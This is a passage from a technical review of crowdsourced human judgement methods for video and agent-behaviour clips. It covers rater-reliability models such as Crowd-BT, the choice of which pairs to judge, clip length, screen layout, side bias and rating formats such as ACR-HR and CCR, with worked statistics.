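If the goal is a ranking, more votes on the same pair may also be a poor use of the budget. Chen and colleagues simulated 4,000 votes on 100 items from raters of mixed reliability, and measured accuracy as the share of all possible pairs that were in the right order in the final ranking. With a plain Bradley-Terry model, accuracy was 0.85 when each of 4,000 pairs got one vote, 0.80 when 400 pairs got ten votes each, and 0.75 when 200 pairs got twenty. Spreading the votes out worked better because each item was compared with more of the others, and the model combined the evidence across pairs. But researchers still need several votes on some pairs to measure rater agreement.

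### Estimating each rater's reliability

A majority vote counts every rater equally. If errors are independent, one rater who is right 90 percent of the time provides stronger evidence than five who all choose the other clip and are each right 60 percent of the time. It is difficult to identify the good raters without knowing the right answers.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates from patient records. Their model gives each rater a table with the probability of each answer for each possible truth. A rater might answer "left" 95 percent of the time when the left clip is better and 40 percent of the time when the right one is, which shows a bias towards the left. Toloka's software documentation page *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* describes how the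 method estimates the true answers from the votes and the current tables, then recalculates the tables from those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

Estimating rater reliability requires overlapping votes, with several raters on each pair and enough pairs per rater to fill in the table. If every pair has only one vote, there is no way to tell who is unreliable. If most raters are fooled in the same way, the model treats their answer as correct. A rater who wasn't fooled then appears to make more mistakes, and may lose influence over other pairs as well.

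Chen and colleagues' own model, Crowd-BT, combines rater reliability with Bradley-Terry scores. Each rater has a number η, the probability of agreeing with the true preference:

P(rater chooses A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

A rater with η = 1 follows Bradley-Terry. At η = 0.5, the rater's answers are random and don't affect the scores. A rater with η near 0 is nearly always wrong, perhaps from misunderstanding the question, so the model reverses their votes. Setting η to 0.95 for everyone gives exactly Christiano and colleagues' 10 percent adjustment, so Crowd-BT in effect estimates that adjustment separately for each person.

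Because the items' scores link different pairs, Crowd-BT can learn about raters who never judged the same pair. The comparisons still have to connect the items, and each rater has to give enough answers. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues varied the raters' average reliability and measured the accuracy of the ranking as before:

| Average reliability of raters | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming at first that everyone is reliable | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold questions |
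|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

In the last row, most raters are usually wrong. Without gold questions, Crowd-BT treats the majority as reliable, reverses the votes of the raters who are right, and produces an almost exactly reversed ranking. The votes alone can't prevent this, because reversing every score and replacing each η with 1 − η gives exactly the same probabilities. A reliable crowd with one ranking therefore can't be distinguished from an unreliable crowd with the opposite ranking.

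Five gold questions were enough to solve the problem because each simulated rater was equally unreliable on every pair. A single η per rater can't describe someone who is excellent on ordinary pairs, including the gold questions, but wrong on a particular kind of pair.

The benefit of Crowd-BT on real data was small. Chen and colleagues had 624 people compare the reading difficulty of 491 documents, which gave 12,728 votes. At each model's best setting, accuracy was 0.698 with Crowd-BT and 0.682 with plain Bradley-Terry. The raters were fairly good to begin with, and they gave only about 20 answers each, which isn't much for judging a person's reliability. Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority answer before fitting the scores did slightly worse than plain Bradley-Terry, probably because a three-to-two split then counts as much as a unanimous vote.

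### Bias, inaccuracy and difficult clips

Researchers have developed similar models for absolute ratings. Janowski and Pinson (2014), in *Subject Bias*, model a rating as the sum of the clip's true quality, the rater's bias and an error. They estimate a rater's bias as the average difference between that person's ratings and the group's average ratings for the same clips. On a five-point scale, typical biases ranged from about −0.6 to 0.6.

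Janowski and Pinson then subtracted these biases in six experiments on high-definition television. The clips' average scores stayed the same, but the ratings were less scattered. As a result, 2.7 percent of clip pairs that had been statistically indistinguishable became distinguishable, while only 0.08 percent changed in the other direction.

*The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment* (Janowski and Pinson, 2015) separates the error into the rater's inaccuracy and the difficulty of scoring the clip. When people rated the same videos more than once, nobody repeated all their scores exactly. *Fix Your Netflix Experiment*, by Janowski, Pinson and colleagues, puts the spread of each of the three components at about 25 percent of the scale in either direction.

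Separating the components requires many people to rate many of the same clips, and repeated ratings help show how inaccurate each person is. A model without a term for difficulty may attribute the effect of a hard clip to the rater, so that someone who happened to get the hardest clips looks careless.

Paired comparison cancels out a rater's overall strictness, but it doesn't remove the effects of the rater's inaccuracy, the difficulty of the comparison, or a bias that affects only some clips, such as a dislike of cartoons.

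Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, leave out difficulty to make the estimates more stable. Their model works even if some ratings are missing. It subtracts each rater's bias and gives more weight to consistent raters, so a rater whose errors are typically half as large as another's gets four times the weight. Someone who answers at random gets very little weight, so researchers don't need to decide whether to exclude them. Janowski and colleagues report that the newest analysis method in ITU's P.910 also weights ratings by reliability.

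This model cannot separate a bias that all raters share from true quality. Li and colleagues require the raters' biases to average zero, because the ratings would look the same if every rater were half a point too generous or if every clip were half a point better. A uniform shift like this doesn't affect comparisons between clips within the study. But a shared liking for artificially sharpened pictures would raise the scores of only some clips, and the model's estimates of their true quality would include that increase.

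### Choosing which pairs to judge

Researchers can also collect fewer votes by skipping comparisons whose results they can already predict. Zhang and colleagues tested this on five video generators with 200 prompts. Each prompt gave ten possible pairs, so there were 2,000 pairs to judge.

Their program first scores every video with automatic quality measures and puts the prompts with the most similar videos first. Annotators judge 200 of these pairs, which gives a first set of Rao-Kupper scores. After that, the further apart two generators' scores are, the more likely the program is to skip a comparison between them. It keeps updating the scores and stops when the ranking is unchanged for five checks in a row.

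Annotators judged an average of 1,068 of the 2,000 pairs, or about 53 percent. The five generators ranked in the same order as with all 2,000 pairs on each of the six questions, which ranged from video quality to overall preference. Some generators were nearly tied, however. On video quality, the bottom two both had a strength of 0.82 in the full data, so it was partly luck that their order stayed the same.

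The main drawback was a less certain score for the winner, Gen2. Gen2 soon rated much better than the other generators, so the program stopped requesting comparisons that involved it, and its score had a much wider confidence interval than theirs. About three quarters of the skipped comparisons that Zhang and colleagues list involved Gen2. Their counts are useful only as rough proportions, since they include 230 skipped comparisons between Gen2 and another generator, Latte, when only 200 such pairs existed.

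The lower end of Gen2's interval was above the other generators' scores, so its first place was secure. The uncertainty matters more to a buyer deciding whether Gen2 is better by enough to justify its price. That buyer would need some of the comparisons that the program skipped.

The savings should grow with the number of generators, since the number of possible pairs rises much faster. In simulations with two to four generators, Zhang and colleagues found that the number of judgements needed grew almost in proportion to the number of generators, but they had to extrapolate beyond four.

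Crowd-BT can choose which rater to ask as well as which pair to show. It uses some votes to test raters on pairs with fairly certain answers, and the rest on uncertain pairs. Chen and colleagues report that this reached 90 percent of the best accuracy on the reading task with 3 percent of the votes. The best accuracy was about 0.70, so this is about 0.63, while a random ordering of the documents would score about 0.50.

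## Experiments on clip length and screen layout

Statistical models can correct some of raters' mistakes after voting. Researchers can also try to prevent mistakes by changing clip length and screen layout, but much of the direct evidence on these choices comes from small laboratory studies rather than crowdsourcing.

### Compressed video

Tests of compressed video typically use ten-second clips, as the ITU recommends. In *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested whether shorter clips would be enough. They recruited 24 postgraduate students and later excluded one whose scores were outliers. Each student watched 100 pairs of videos on a large screen in a darkened room. Each pair was an original video and a damaged version of it, played one after the other in random order. The pairs covered every combination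 of four videos, five kinds of damage (four strengths of compression and a blur) and five durations (1.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds).

The students said which version was worse, then rated both on a scale from "bad" to "excellent", which the researchers converted to 0–100. The paper defines accuracy as the average gap between the two ratings, since a viewer who notices the damage should rate the damaged version lower. This is not the share of correct choices, and a student who exaggerates small differences also counts as more accurate.

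Accuracy rose steadily as clip length increased from 1.5 to 7 seconds and dipped slightly at 10, but the differences were very small. The overall effect of length was significant (p = .032) and accounted for about 11 percent of the variation after allowing for differences between students. Accuracy was significantly lower at 1.5 seconds than at 5, 7 or 10 (p-values between .024 and .036). The three longest lengths did not differ significantly from one another, and the straight-line trend across all five lengths was weak (a correlation of 0.16, p = .088). The researchers say they adjusted for multiple comparisons using "Tukey's least significant difference". It is unclear how strict this adjustment was, because the name combines a strict method with a lenient one.

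Length mattered most when the damage was moderate. The blur and the heaviest compression were obvious even in 1.5 seconds. Of the four videos, only a shot of bottles showed a significant effect of length on its own. Its camera stops moving for the last three seconds, which probably makes damage easier to see, so the ten-second version may have helped because of that footage rather than its length.

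Mercer Moss and colleagues recommend five-second clips. If voting takes five seconds, a pair then takes 15 seconds, instead of 25 with ten-second clips. Twelve students named five seconds as the shortest length they felt confident judging, eight named three seconds, and nobody needed ten. The recommendation covers only this rating method and videos that look much the same throughout. The study provides better evidence against 1.5-second clips than for treating five seconds as equal to ten, because a small difference could easily go undetected with only 23 people.

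### Agent behaviour

The robot clips that Christiano and colleagues used last 1.5 seconds, the length that did worst with compressed video. They found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. One comparison of three-second clips therefore improves the reward model more than one comparison of 1.5-second clips, but less than two. The paper gives no figures for this.

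The paper explains its choice of clip length. With very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved no time. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in line with the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this second pattern held. Suppose a pair of half-second clips and a pair of 1.5-second clips both take three seconds to judge, and a pair of three-second clips takes six. In a minute, a rater can judge 20 pairs at either of the shorter lengths but only 10 at the longest. The 1.5-second clips are then better than the half-second ones, because they show more behaviour and take no longer to judge.

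Christiano and colleagues also trained reward models on single frames, for the robot tasks only. These models did much worse than models trained on the same number of clips, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well. The labels in this test were synthetic, so confusion among human raters can't explain the result. A more likely reason is that comparing two clips covers dozens of moments instead of only two.

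People would probably find single frames harder still, since a picture of Hopper in mid-air doesn't show which way it is moving. Even clips can be too short. The agent trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level of the Atari game Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game were confusing.

Other researchers have studied length without human raters. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tests synthetic preferences between segments of 1 to 20 steps. Longer segments clearly improved the results in some settings and made no visible difference in others. *SP3O* (2026) mathematically analyses the trade-off between the length and number of segments when a rater can view only a fixed number of steps. With 12,000 steps, the rater can compare 600 pairs of ten-step segments or 100 pairs of 60-step segments. With very short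 segments, the rater has to guess how each situation will turn out, while with long ones the rater sees fewer segments, so the estimate depends more on which ones they happened to see. The best length is somewhere in between and depends on how good the rater's guesses are.

### Why the best length differs

Compression damage usually lasts for the whole clip, so extra seconds give the viewer time to check more of the picture but don't change what they are judging. After about five seconds, there may be little damage left to find.

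A rater gives a single answer even when an agent's behaviour changes during a clip. If Hopper makes two good hops and then falls, the rater still presses only one key, and the reward model has to infer which part decided the answer. Shorter clips would separate the hops from the fall, but a clip that ended just before the fall would make the behaviour look better than it was.

Codec researchers need an accurate score for each clip, so it is worth spending longer on each one. Researchers training a reward model need information about many situations and can tolerate some wrong answers, so they may gain more from collecting extra comparisons than from making each one more accurate.

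Neither result transfers easily to ranking video generators, where trimming a clip can remove the very thing raters should be judging.

### Side by side, toggled or split

Williams, Evdokimov and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of artifacts in clean and corrupted video pairs*, compared three ways of showing a clean video and a damaged copy. One showed the two side by side. Another showed one at a time and let the viewer toggle between them. The third showed both in a single frame, with one video to the left of a movable seam and the other to the right. Five participants marked where they saw compression, added noise or ghosting (faint trails or double images).

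Participants found about 25 percent of the damaged pixels with every layout. How much they found did depend on the kind of damage, and ghosting was the hardest to find. They looked over more of the screen when the videos were side by side, and moved the mouse more with the split screen. Only one participant's completion time differed significantly between layouts.

Five people are too few to show that the layouts are equally good. If the benefit of one layout over another varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the five showed no difference on average, the 95 percent confidence interval would still run from about −12 to +12 points. One layout could therefore help people find 37 percent of the damage instead of 25, and a study of this size could easily miss it.

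Toggling and split screens also require both videos to show the same scene frame by frame, as two compressed copies do. With two different robot runs, a split screen would join half of one robot to half of another.

A more common choice is between playing two clips at the same time, which divides the rater's attention, and playing them one after the other, which relies on memory. Memory is probably the bigger problem for ten-second clips with subtle damage, while divided attention is probably the bigger problem for 1.5-second clips in which a robot may stumble for a few frames.

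Researchers show paired clips either one after the other or at the same time. *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices* (2018) describes a test that plays two versions in turn. In *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026), participants watched two versions at once on separate displays, for as long as they liked, and held down a key to see the original on both.

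These studies used different videos, screens and questions, so comparing their results would not show which method is better. The toggled condition in the experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, but it had only five participants, who searched for damaged pixels instead of choosing the better clip. A direct test would randomly assign crowd raters to see the same pairs of clips either together or in turn, and would include pairs with known answers so that researchers could compare error rates.

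### Plain and distracting pages

The page around a video may also affect judgements. In 2019, researchers ran crowdsourced experiments in which people watched videos on either a plain grey background or an imitation of a YouTube page. Some of the videos paused for six seconds, as if the connection had stalled. Participants rated one video at a time rather than comparing pairs.

In the first experiment, 278 workers passed the reliability checks and rated 30-second videos with one pause or none. The pauses lowered their ratings, but the type of page had no significant effect on them. A later experiment used 60-second videos with two pauses and a more realistic page, where people could "like" the video, write a comment or click on another video. Of the 822 workers who finished, 451 passed the checks. Again the page had no significant effect on rated quality, how annoying people found the pauses,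 or whether they would accept such a service.

However, more than half of the 230 workers who saw the busier page scrolled during the video, and about a third of the 230 scrolled far enough to lose sight of the video for a while. On that page 28.3 percent missed at least one pause, compared with 22.6 percent on the plain page. This difference was not significant either, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points lower on the busier page to 14 points higher, so a sizeable effect remains possible. The checks may also have hidden part of any effect, because they tended to remove people who had been looking at something else.

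Workers who used the page's buttons or links gave higher average ratings than those who didn't (4.38 against 4.07). They also tended to notice fewer pauses, which could explain the higher ratings. But workers chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more generous or less attentive. The safer design is to leave out anything raters don't need, since a plain page gave similar ratings and is simpler to build.

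### Comparing groups of behaviours

A layout can also show more than two clips. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that lets people compare groups of an agent's behaviours. The program first measures how similar the behaviours are, allowing for differences in speed. It then joins similar behaviours into groups, and similar groups into larger ones.

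The result is a circular chart with single behaviours in the innermost ring and increasingly large groups in the outer rings. Grey lines across the middle mark suggested comparisons, on which the reward models disagree, and coloured lines mark comparisons the user has already made. Clicking a group shows its videos. The user puts two groups side by side, removes or moves any videos that don't belong, and chooses the better group.

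Each choice between two groups of behaviours produces several labels. If one group has five behaviours and the other three, the program creates five pairs, so that every behaviour appears at least once. When the researchers tried using every possible pair (15 in this example), the agents often got stuck with poor behaviour. The five labels are not independent, because the user hasn't judged each pair separately, and one wrong choice can make all five wrong.

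Ten people tested this interface against an ordinary pairwise one by using both, in counterbalanced order, to teach Hopper to move right. Their written rule was nearly the same as the one Christiano and colleagues had used. With each interface, participants gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds, and the program retrained the models between rounds.

The groupwise interface produced 86.7 percent more labels than the pairwise one in the same time, and 10.8 percent of its labels were wrong, compared with 12.8 percent for the pairwise interface. It therefore produced about 167 correct labels for every 87 correct pairwise labels. Robots trained with groupwise feedback earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained with pairwise feedback.

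The groupwise interface led to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven of ten sessions about a third of the time. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim the result is statistically significant. The paper's headline improvement of 69 percent comes from a simulated user that chose comparisons by looking up the true rewards, which a real user can't do.

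The participants were also very different from typical crowd workers. All had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year, and they had half an hour of training before they began. They rated the groupwise interface as more efficient and more useful but harder to use. A crowd worker who is paid per answer might choose large groups carelessly, and each careless click would do more damage than a wrong key press on a single pair.

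Studies of other tasks offer some evidence on whether a richer interface helps. Jonell, Yoon and Wolfert (2021), in *HEMVIP*, had people rate several videos in parallel and got results close to those of earlier pairwise studies. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained annotators a new page for judging text summaries, with a tool for highlighting matching words. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, but the new page also asked for a ranking instead of a single best summary, and this harder task may have caused the drop. All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, though one never used it.

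### Side and order bias

Side bias is a tendency to choose the clip on one side of the screen regardless of what it shows. When clips play in turn, order bias is a tendency to choose the clip in one position, first or second, regardless of content. Mercer Moss and colleagues cite evidence that viewers react more strongly when quality drops than when it improves. If so, the difference in quality between the same two clips could seem larger when the better one plays first.

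Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, looked for side bias in four sets of paired comparisons, none of which used video. In one, 94 volunteers judged which of two people in photographs was older, and their method flagged 17 of the volunteers. Some had chosen the same side every time, including one who chose left in all 63 comparisons. In another, on picture quality, 13 people who judged versions of one image always chose left. The researchers found that the page had the left button selected by default, so those people could submit answers without choosing anything.

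Reviewers for *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) picked the image most like a reference, and they favoured images displayed closer to it. This bias was strongest when the candidates looked much alike, but it had little effect on the results. For *SENSEI* (2020), Mechanical Turk workers rated videos in random order, and a video's place in the sequence had little effect on its rating.

Randomising the sides prevents this bias from favouring one system, but it doesn't correct individual labels. Suppose a rater presses left without looking on 30 percent of pairs, and picks the better clip 90 percent of the time on the rest. The rater is right on 93 percent of pairs when the better clip is on the left and 63 percent when it is on the right, which averages to 78 percent over many randomised pairs. The better system still wins, but 22 percent of the labels used to train a reward model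 on this rater's answers are wrong, compared with 10 percent without the bias.

This rater would choose left about 65 times in 100, since 30 choices are automatically left and the other 70 split evenly. A binomial test can show whether such a count is likely to be chance. If the computer tosses a fair coin to place each pair, a careful rater's preferred clip is equally likely to be on either side, whatever the rater's taste. The number of left choices then behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A count of 65 is three standard deviations above the average.

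The exact probability that an unbiased rater chooses left k times is C(100, k) × 0.5¹⁰⁰, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k pairs out of 100. Summing this from k = 65 to k = 100 gives 0.0018. Including equally uneven splits toward the right doubles it to 0.0035, so an unbiased rater would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 285 times. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rater's true rate of choosing left is about 55 to 74 percent, so the bias could be slight or severe.

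The test is weak for raters who give few answers. A rater who chooses left 13 times out of 20 has the same 65 percent rate, but the p-value is 0.26.

The answers must also be independent. The experts recruited by Shao and colleagues each judged about 80 pairs and answered three questions per pair. Someone who prefers the left video on one question will often prefer it on the others, so a test that treated the roughly 240 answers as independent would flag too many careful people.

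Xu and colleagues show why a simple limit on the share of left answers can mislead. In their data on reading difficulty, two people each chose left six times out of six. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six pairs and the other on only three, and the researchers' method flagged only the second. An unbiased rater has a 1 in 64 chance of choosing left all six times, so in a large crowd a few people will do it by luck. The model treats each vote as the difference between the two items' scores, plus the rater's side bias, plus a random error, so it can take into account whether the left-hand item had the higher score.

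Researchers can also show each pair twice with the sides swapped, as *FVV Live* (2020) did with 30 pairs of videos. A rater who chooses left both times has voted once for each system, so the two votes cancel out. This could indicate side bias, or the rater may have seen little difference between the clips. Showing each pair twice also doubles the viewing time, and the rater has already seen both clips by the second showing.

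## Experiments on ratings, comparisons and ties

With any page layout, a rater can score each clip separately, say how much better one is than the other, or just pick one. Most experiments comparing these formats come from video quality research.

### The standard formats

Suppose researchers have a clip of a woman talking on a video call and a copy compressed for a slow connection. In absolute category rating (ACR), a rater sees the copy among other clips and scores it from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). If the copy gets a 3, the researchers can't tell from that score alone whether the compression or a cheap webcam lowered the rating.

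ACR with a hidden reference (ACR-HR) addresses this by including the original in the same session without identifying it. If a rater gives the copy a 3 and the original a 4, the copy's adjusted score is 3 − 4 + 5 = 4, on a scale where 5 means "as good as the original". In degradation category rating, raters see the original first and then rate how bad the damage in the copy is.

In comparison category rating (CCR), the rater watches both clips in random order and grades the second against the first, from "much worse" (−3) to "much better" (+3). Plain pair comparison asks only which clip is better.

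The July 2026 edition of ITU's P.910 is in force but still marked "prepublished", and only people with an ITU "TIES" account can open the text. In the superseded 2023 edition, which is free, ITU lists a hidden reference, a skip option and side-by-side presentation as acceptable changes to the basic methods, but calls adding more levels to the scale controversial.

### Hidden references and graded comparison

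*Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025) compared ACR-HR with CCR in six studies on Prolific, using 15 clips of people talking to a camera. Ten clips had good picture quality (average score 4.65) and five had fair quality (average score 3.4).

The clips were processed in 87 ways, including blur, compression, frozen frames, and shrinking followed by enlargement. Each condition received about 80 valid votes per method for the good sources and about 40 for the fair ones.

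Naderi and Cutler used a second set of videos to test choices for a bitrate ladder, the list video-call services use to decide which resolution to send at each connection speed. They tested 18 combinations of resolution and bitrate, with roughly 180 to 210 votes per method on each combination for good sources and about 90 for fair ones.

ACR-HR was about twice as fast as CCR and cost about half as much. Across the 87 conditions, its average scores correlated with those from CCR at 0.97 for good sources and 0.96 for fair ones. Based on these figures, there seems to be little reason to pay for comparisons.

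But the methods implied very different bitrate ladders. For good 1080p video, quality stopped improving noticeably at 8.0 megabits per second under ACR-HR and at 4.9 under CCR. For good 720p video, ACR-HR gave the lower bitrate, 2.7 megabits per second compared with 4.6 under CCR.

Naderi and Cutler then chose five pairs of settings that mattered for the ladder, such as 720p video at 2.7 and 4.9 megabits per second, and had raters simply choose between the two in each pair. They checked whether the same differences were statistically significant under each method.

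| Source quality | CCR matched plain choice | ACR-HR matched plain choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 of 5 pairs (100%) | 2 of 5 pairs (40%) |
| Fair | 3 of 5 pairs (60%) | 1 of 5 pairs (20%) |

Five pairs is a very small sample. For good sources, the two methods differed on three pairs, and CCR matched plain choice on all three. If each method had been equally likely to match plain choice, one or the other would have matched it on all three a quarter of the time. The researchers also picked the pairs for their importance to one kind of decision, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

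Plain choice is also an imperfect standard, and like CCR, it shows raters two clips at once or in succession. This similarity did not guarantee that the results would match, because raters in CCR compared each compressed version with the original, whereas in plain choice they compared two compressed versions with each other.

### Why a smaller spread was misleading

The standard deviations of individual scores were 0.73 to 0.84 for ACR-HR and 0.69 to 0.90 for CCR. Naderi and Cutler divided these by the practical range of each scale, which gave 0.18 to 0.21 for ACR-HR and 0.23 to 0.30 for CCR. By this measure, raters agreed more closely when they used ACR-HR.

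The published figures imply that the researchers divided by 4 for ACR-HR and 3 for CCR. But the full CCR scale runs from −3 to +3, and dividing by its range of 6 would give CCR a spread of only 0.12 to 0.15 and reverse the result.

A small spread is also useless if the clips' average scores are equally close together. If everyone gave every clip a 4, the spread would be zero, but the test could not distinguish the clips. ACR-HR scores did bunch together, especially for fair sources, probably partly because lower-scoring originals have less room to fall. A copy of an original that scored 3.4 can lose at most 2.4 points before reaching the bottom of the scale, while a copy of one that scored 4.65 can lose 3.65.

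For example, suppose two bitrates average 4.2 and 4.3 with ACR-HR, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With CCR they average −0.6 and −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If the votes are independent, the difference reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors with about 490 votes per bitrate for ACR-HR, but only about 70 for CCR. Even at twice the price per vote, CCR would cost less than a third as much.

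The correlations can be high despite this problem because many of the 87 conditions differed greatly in quality. Almost any method can rank a badly blurred clip below a clean one, but designing a bitrate ladder requires telling neighbouring settings apart.

CCR also detected improvements over the original, such as when an AI model sharpened an enlarged clip. ACR-HR allows adjusted scores above 5 in principle, but was less sensitive in practice. Naderi and Cutler (2022) found that single-clip and two-clip methods ranked some videos very differently when the original was poor or the damage was easy to miss. For example, a rater who sees only the copy may not notice that compression has changed the colour of someone's shirt.

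### When single-clip ratings work well

Pinson and Wolf (2003), in *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, found much closer agreement between the two approaches. They reused 185 clips from six laboratory experiments, five of which had shown viewers both the original and the damaged version. Twenty new viewers watched one clip at a time and moved a slider continuously as the quality changed.

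The researchers subtracted each viewer's score for the hidden original from the slider position at the end of each eight- or nine-second clip. The resulting scores correlated with the old scores at 0.94. Four laboratories had collected one of the older datasets, and one of them gave unusual results. The other three laboratories' scores correlated with each other at 0.91 to 0.94, and the slider scores correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.93. Changing the method therefore made little more difference than changing the laboratory.

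These clips ranged from excellent television pictures to VHS recordings and corrupted digital video. In the one dataset limited to high-quality systems, the correlation fell to 0.78. The typical error was still about 5 points on a 100-point scale, but the clips' scores had a standard deviation of less than 7. An error of 5 points could easily put two neighbouring clips in the wrong order, so this result fits what Naderi and Cutler found for bitrate ladders.

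Ratings also depended on what viewers had already seen. In one viewing order, a VHS clip came near the start, before viewers had seen any studio-quality video in the main test, and several gave it a perfect score. Removing the five VHS clips raised the correlation for that dataset from 0.89 to 0.99. Pinson and Wolf recommend at least two random orders, and ideally a different one for each viewer.

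In the two-clip tests, some viewers who scored both clips put the scores in the wrong boxes. For one video, most score differences were around 77, but one was −75. If viewers had only chosen between the clips, the same mistake would have counted as just one wrong vote.

### Adaptive comparison on phones

*Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices*, a paper from Twitter, tested whether a method gives the same result on another day. Viewers watched 30 ten-second clips on iPhones at low, medium and high quality. One session contained the low and medium versions, and the other the medium and high versions. The medium versions were therefore the better half of one session and the worse half of the other.

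About 22 people took part in each session for each method. In the adaptive method, they compared each test clip with a version of the same clip at one of 50 quality levels. A program used their earlier answers to choose the most informative level, then estimated the level at which a rater would be equally likely to choose either version.

The table gives the effect sizes, which are differences in quality relative to the variation between raters.

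| Versions compared | Single-clip rating | Rating after a high-quality version | Adaptive comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 2.80 | 1.28 | 4.50 |
| Medium and high | 1.92 | 1.31 | 2.70 |
| Medium and medium, on different days | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

The last row should be close to zero because its videos were identical. Only single-clip rating produced a statistically significant false difference. Adaptive comparison had the smallest false difference and the largest real ones. The paper states that showing a high-quality version first also gave larger real differences than single-clip rating, but its figures show the opposite.

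The test somewhat favoured adaptive comparison. The researchers excluded up to four people's results per condition because their answers were too inconsistent to fit a curve, which probably made the remaining results look more precise. They excluded nobody from the single-clip ratings. Both methods used 60 trials per session, but each comparison showed two clips, so raters watched twice as much video in comparison sessions.

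The method also requires every clip at 50 quality levels. This is practical when a codec produces the levels, but not for clips of a robot trying to pick up a cup, because nobody can make 50 versions of the attempt that are evenly spaced in quality.

### Ratings and choices for animated gestures

Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, tested ratings and pairwise comparisons on videos of a talking, gesturing avatar. They recruited 130 people on Prolific, of whom 100 passed the attention checks. Each person judged ten pairs by choosing the more human-like video or "equal", and also rated both videos in each pair from 1 to 5. The order of the two tasks varied.

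Choices were more reliable than ratings. When averaged over 12 people, choices had an estimated reliability of 0.77 and ratings 0.62. For a single person, the weighted kappas were only 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for ratings, so neither format would be a good basis for decisions that rest on one vote.

The rank correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.46. If there were no ties, this would mean that the methods put about 73 percent of pairs in the same order. They agreed better on the broad result, since both found that removing the gesture model's access to the text made a larger difference than removing its access to the audio.

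In the avatar study, raters took about 25 seconds per pair to choose and 31 to rate, whereas Naderi and Cutler found that rating was twice as fast as comparing. Differences in study design explain much of this discrepancy. The avatar raters had to watch two videos in either format, but choosing required one answer instead of two and let them play both videos at once. In Naderi and Cutler's study, CCR required raters to watch a second clip for every answer.

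Wolfert and colleagues recommend ratings when there are more than three systems, but researchers still use pairwise choices for larger sets. For *RoboGesture* (2026), 100 people compared five gesture generators on 20 speech recordings from each benchmark. This produced 200 pairs, and each person judged 40, so each pair received about 20 judgements. Rating would have required scores for only 100 videos. Participants could not call a tie.

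### Guessing or answering "not sure"

Researchers have offered an undecided option since the nineteenth century, when Gustav Fechner split undecided answers equally between the two alternatives. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) does the same with "not sure" answers from Mechanical Turk workers. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) justifies the option by citing earlier work in which it reduced stress and fatigue.

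Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) tested a "not sure" option in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, using a task with a known answer. Mechanical Turk workers saw two pictures of black dots, one with 300 dots and the other with 302 to 340, and chose the one with more. Each worker answered 40 questions with a "not sure" button and 40 without it. The researchers kept the results of 235 people.

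The share of correct answers followed the number of dots more closely with the button than without it, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.83. A smooth curve also fitted the answers better with the button. Workers rated the task slightly less mentally demanding, with a median of 75 out of 100 instead of 77.5, but median overall workload was the same.

The published counts also show a drawback of the "not sure" option. Workers were right 71.7 percent of the time when they had to choose. When they could answer "not sure", they scored 70.3 percent, counting each of those answers as half right. If the option didn't change their other answers, the guesses it replaced would have been right about 65 percent of the time. Workers who felt unsure therefore still had some useful information, and splitting their answers equally discarded it.

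This may explain why the button raised the estimated threshold, the number of extra dots people need to be right 75 percent of the time, from about 25 to 27. The button did not make this estimate more precise either.

Workers also used the "not sure" button less than they should have. On the hardest question, which compared 302 dots with 300, only 14 percent of answers were "not sure". Of the other answers, 210 were right and 190 were wrong, which is close to guessing. A low number of ties in a dataset therefore doesn't prove that raters could see the differences.

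These results give some support to studies such as *WorldJen* that don't allow ties, at least when the goal is to detect small differences. But the questions about dots have a correct answer, while two videos may be equally good. A tie option is more useful if researchers want to know how often that happens, or if their model can use ties, as Rao and Kupper's does.

### What hurried raters can do to the results

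Each answer format preserves different information and gives hurried raters a different shortcut.

| Answer | Information it keeps | Possible shortcut | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | How good each clip is | Give every clip the same score | Differences between clips shrink |
| Forced choice | Which clip is better | Always choose the same side | Results move towards an even split if sides are random |
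| "Tie" | Which pairs seem equal | Call every pair a tie | Systems look more alike than they are |
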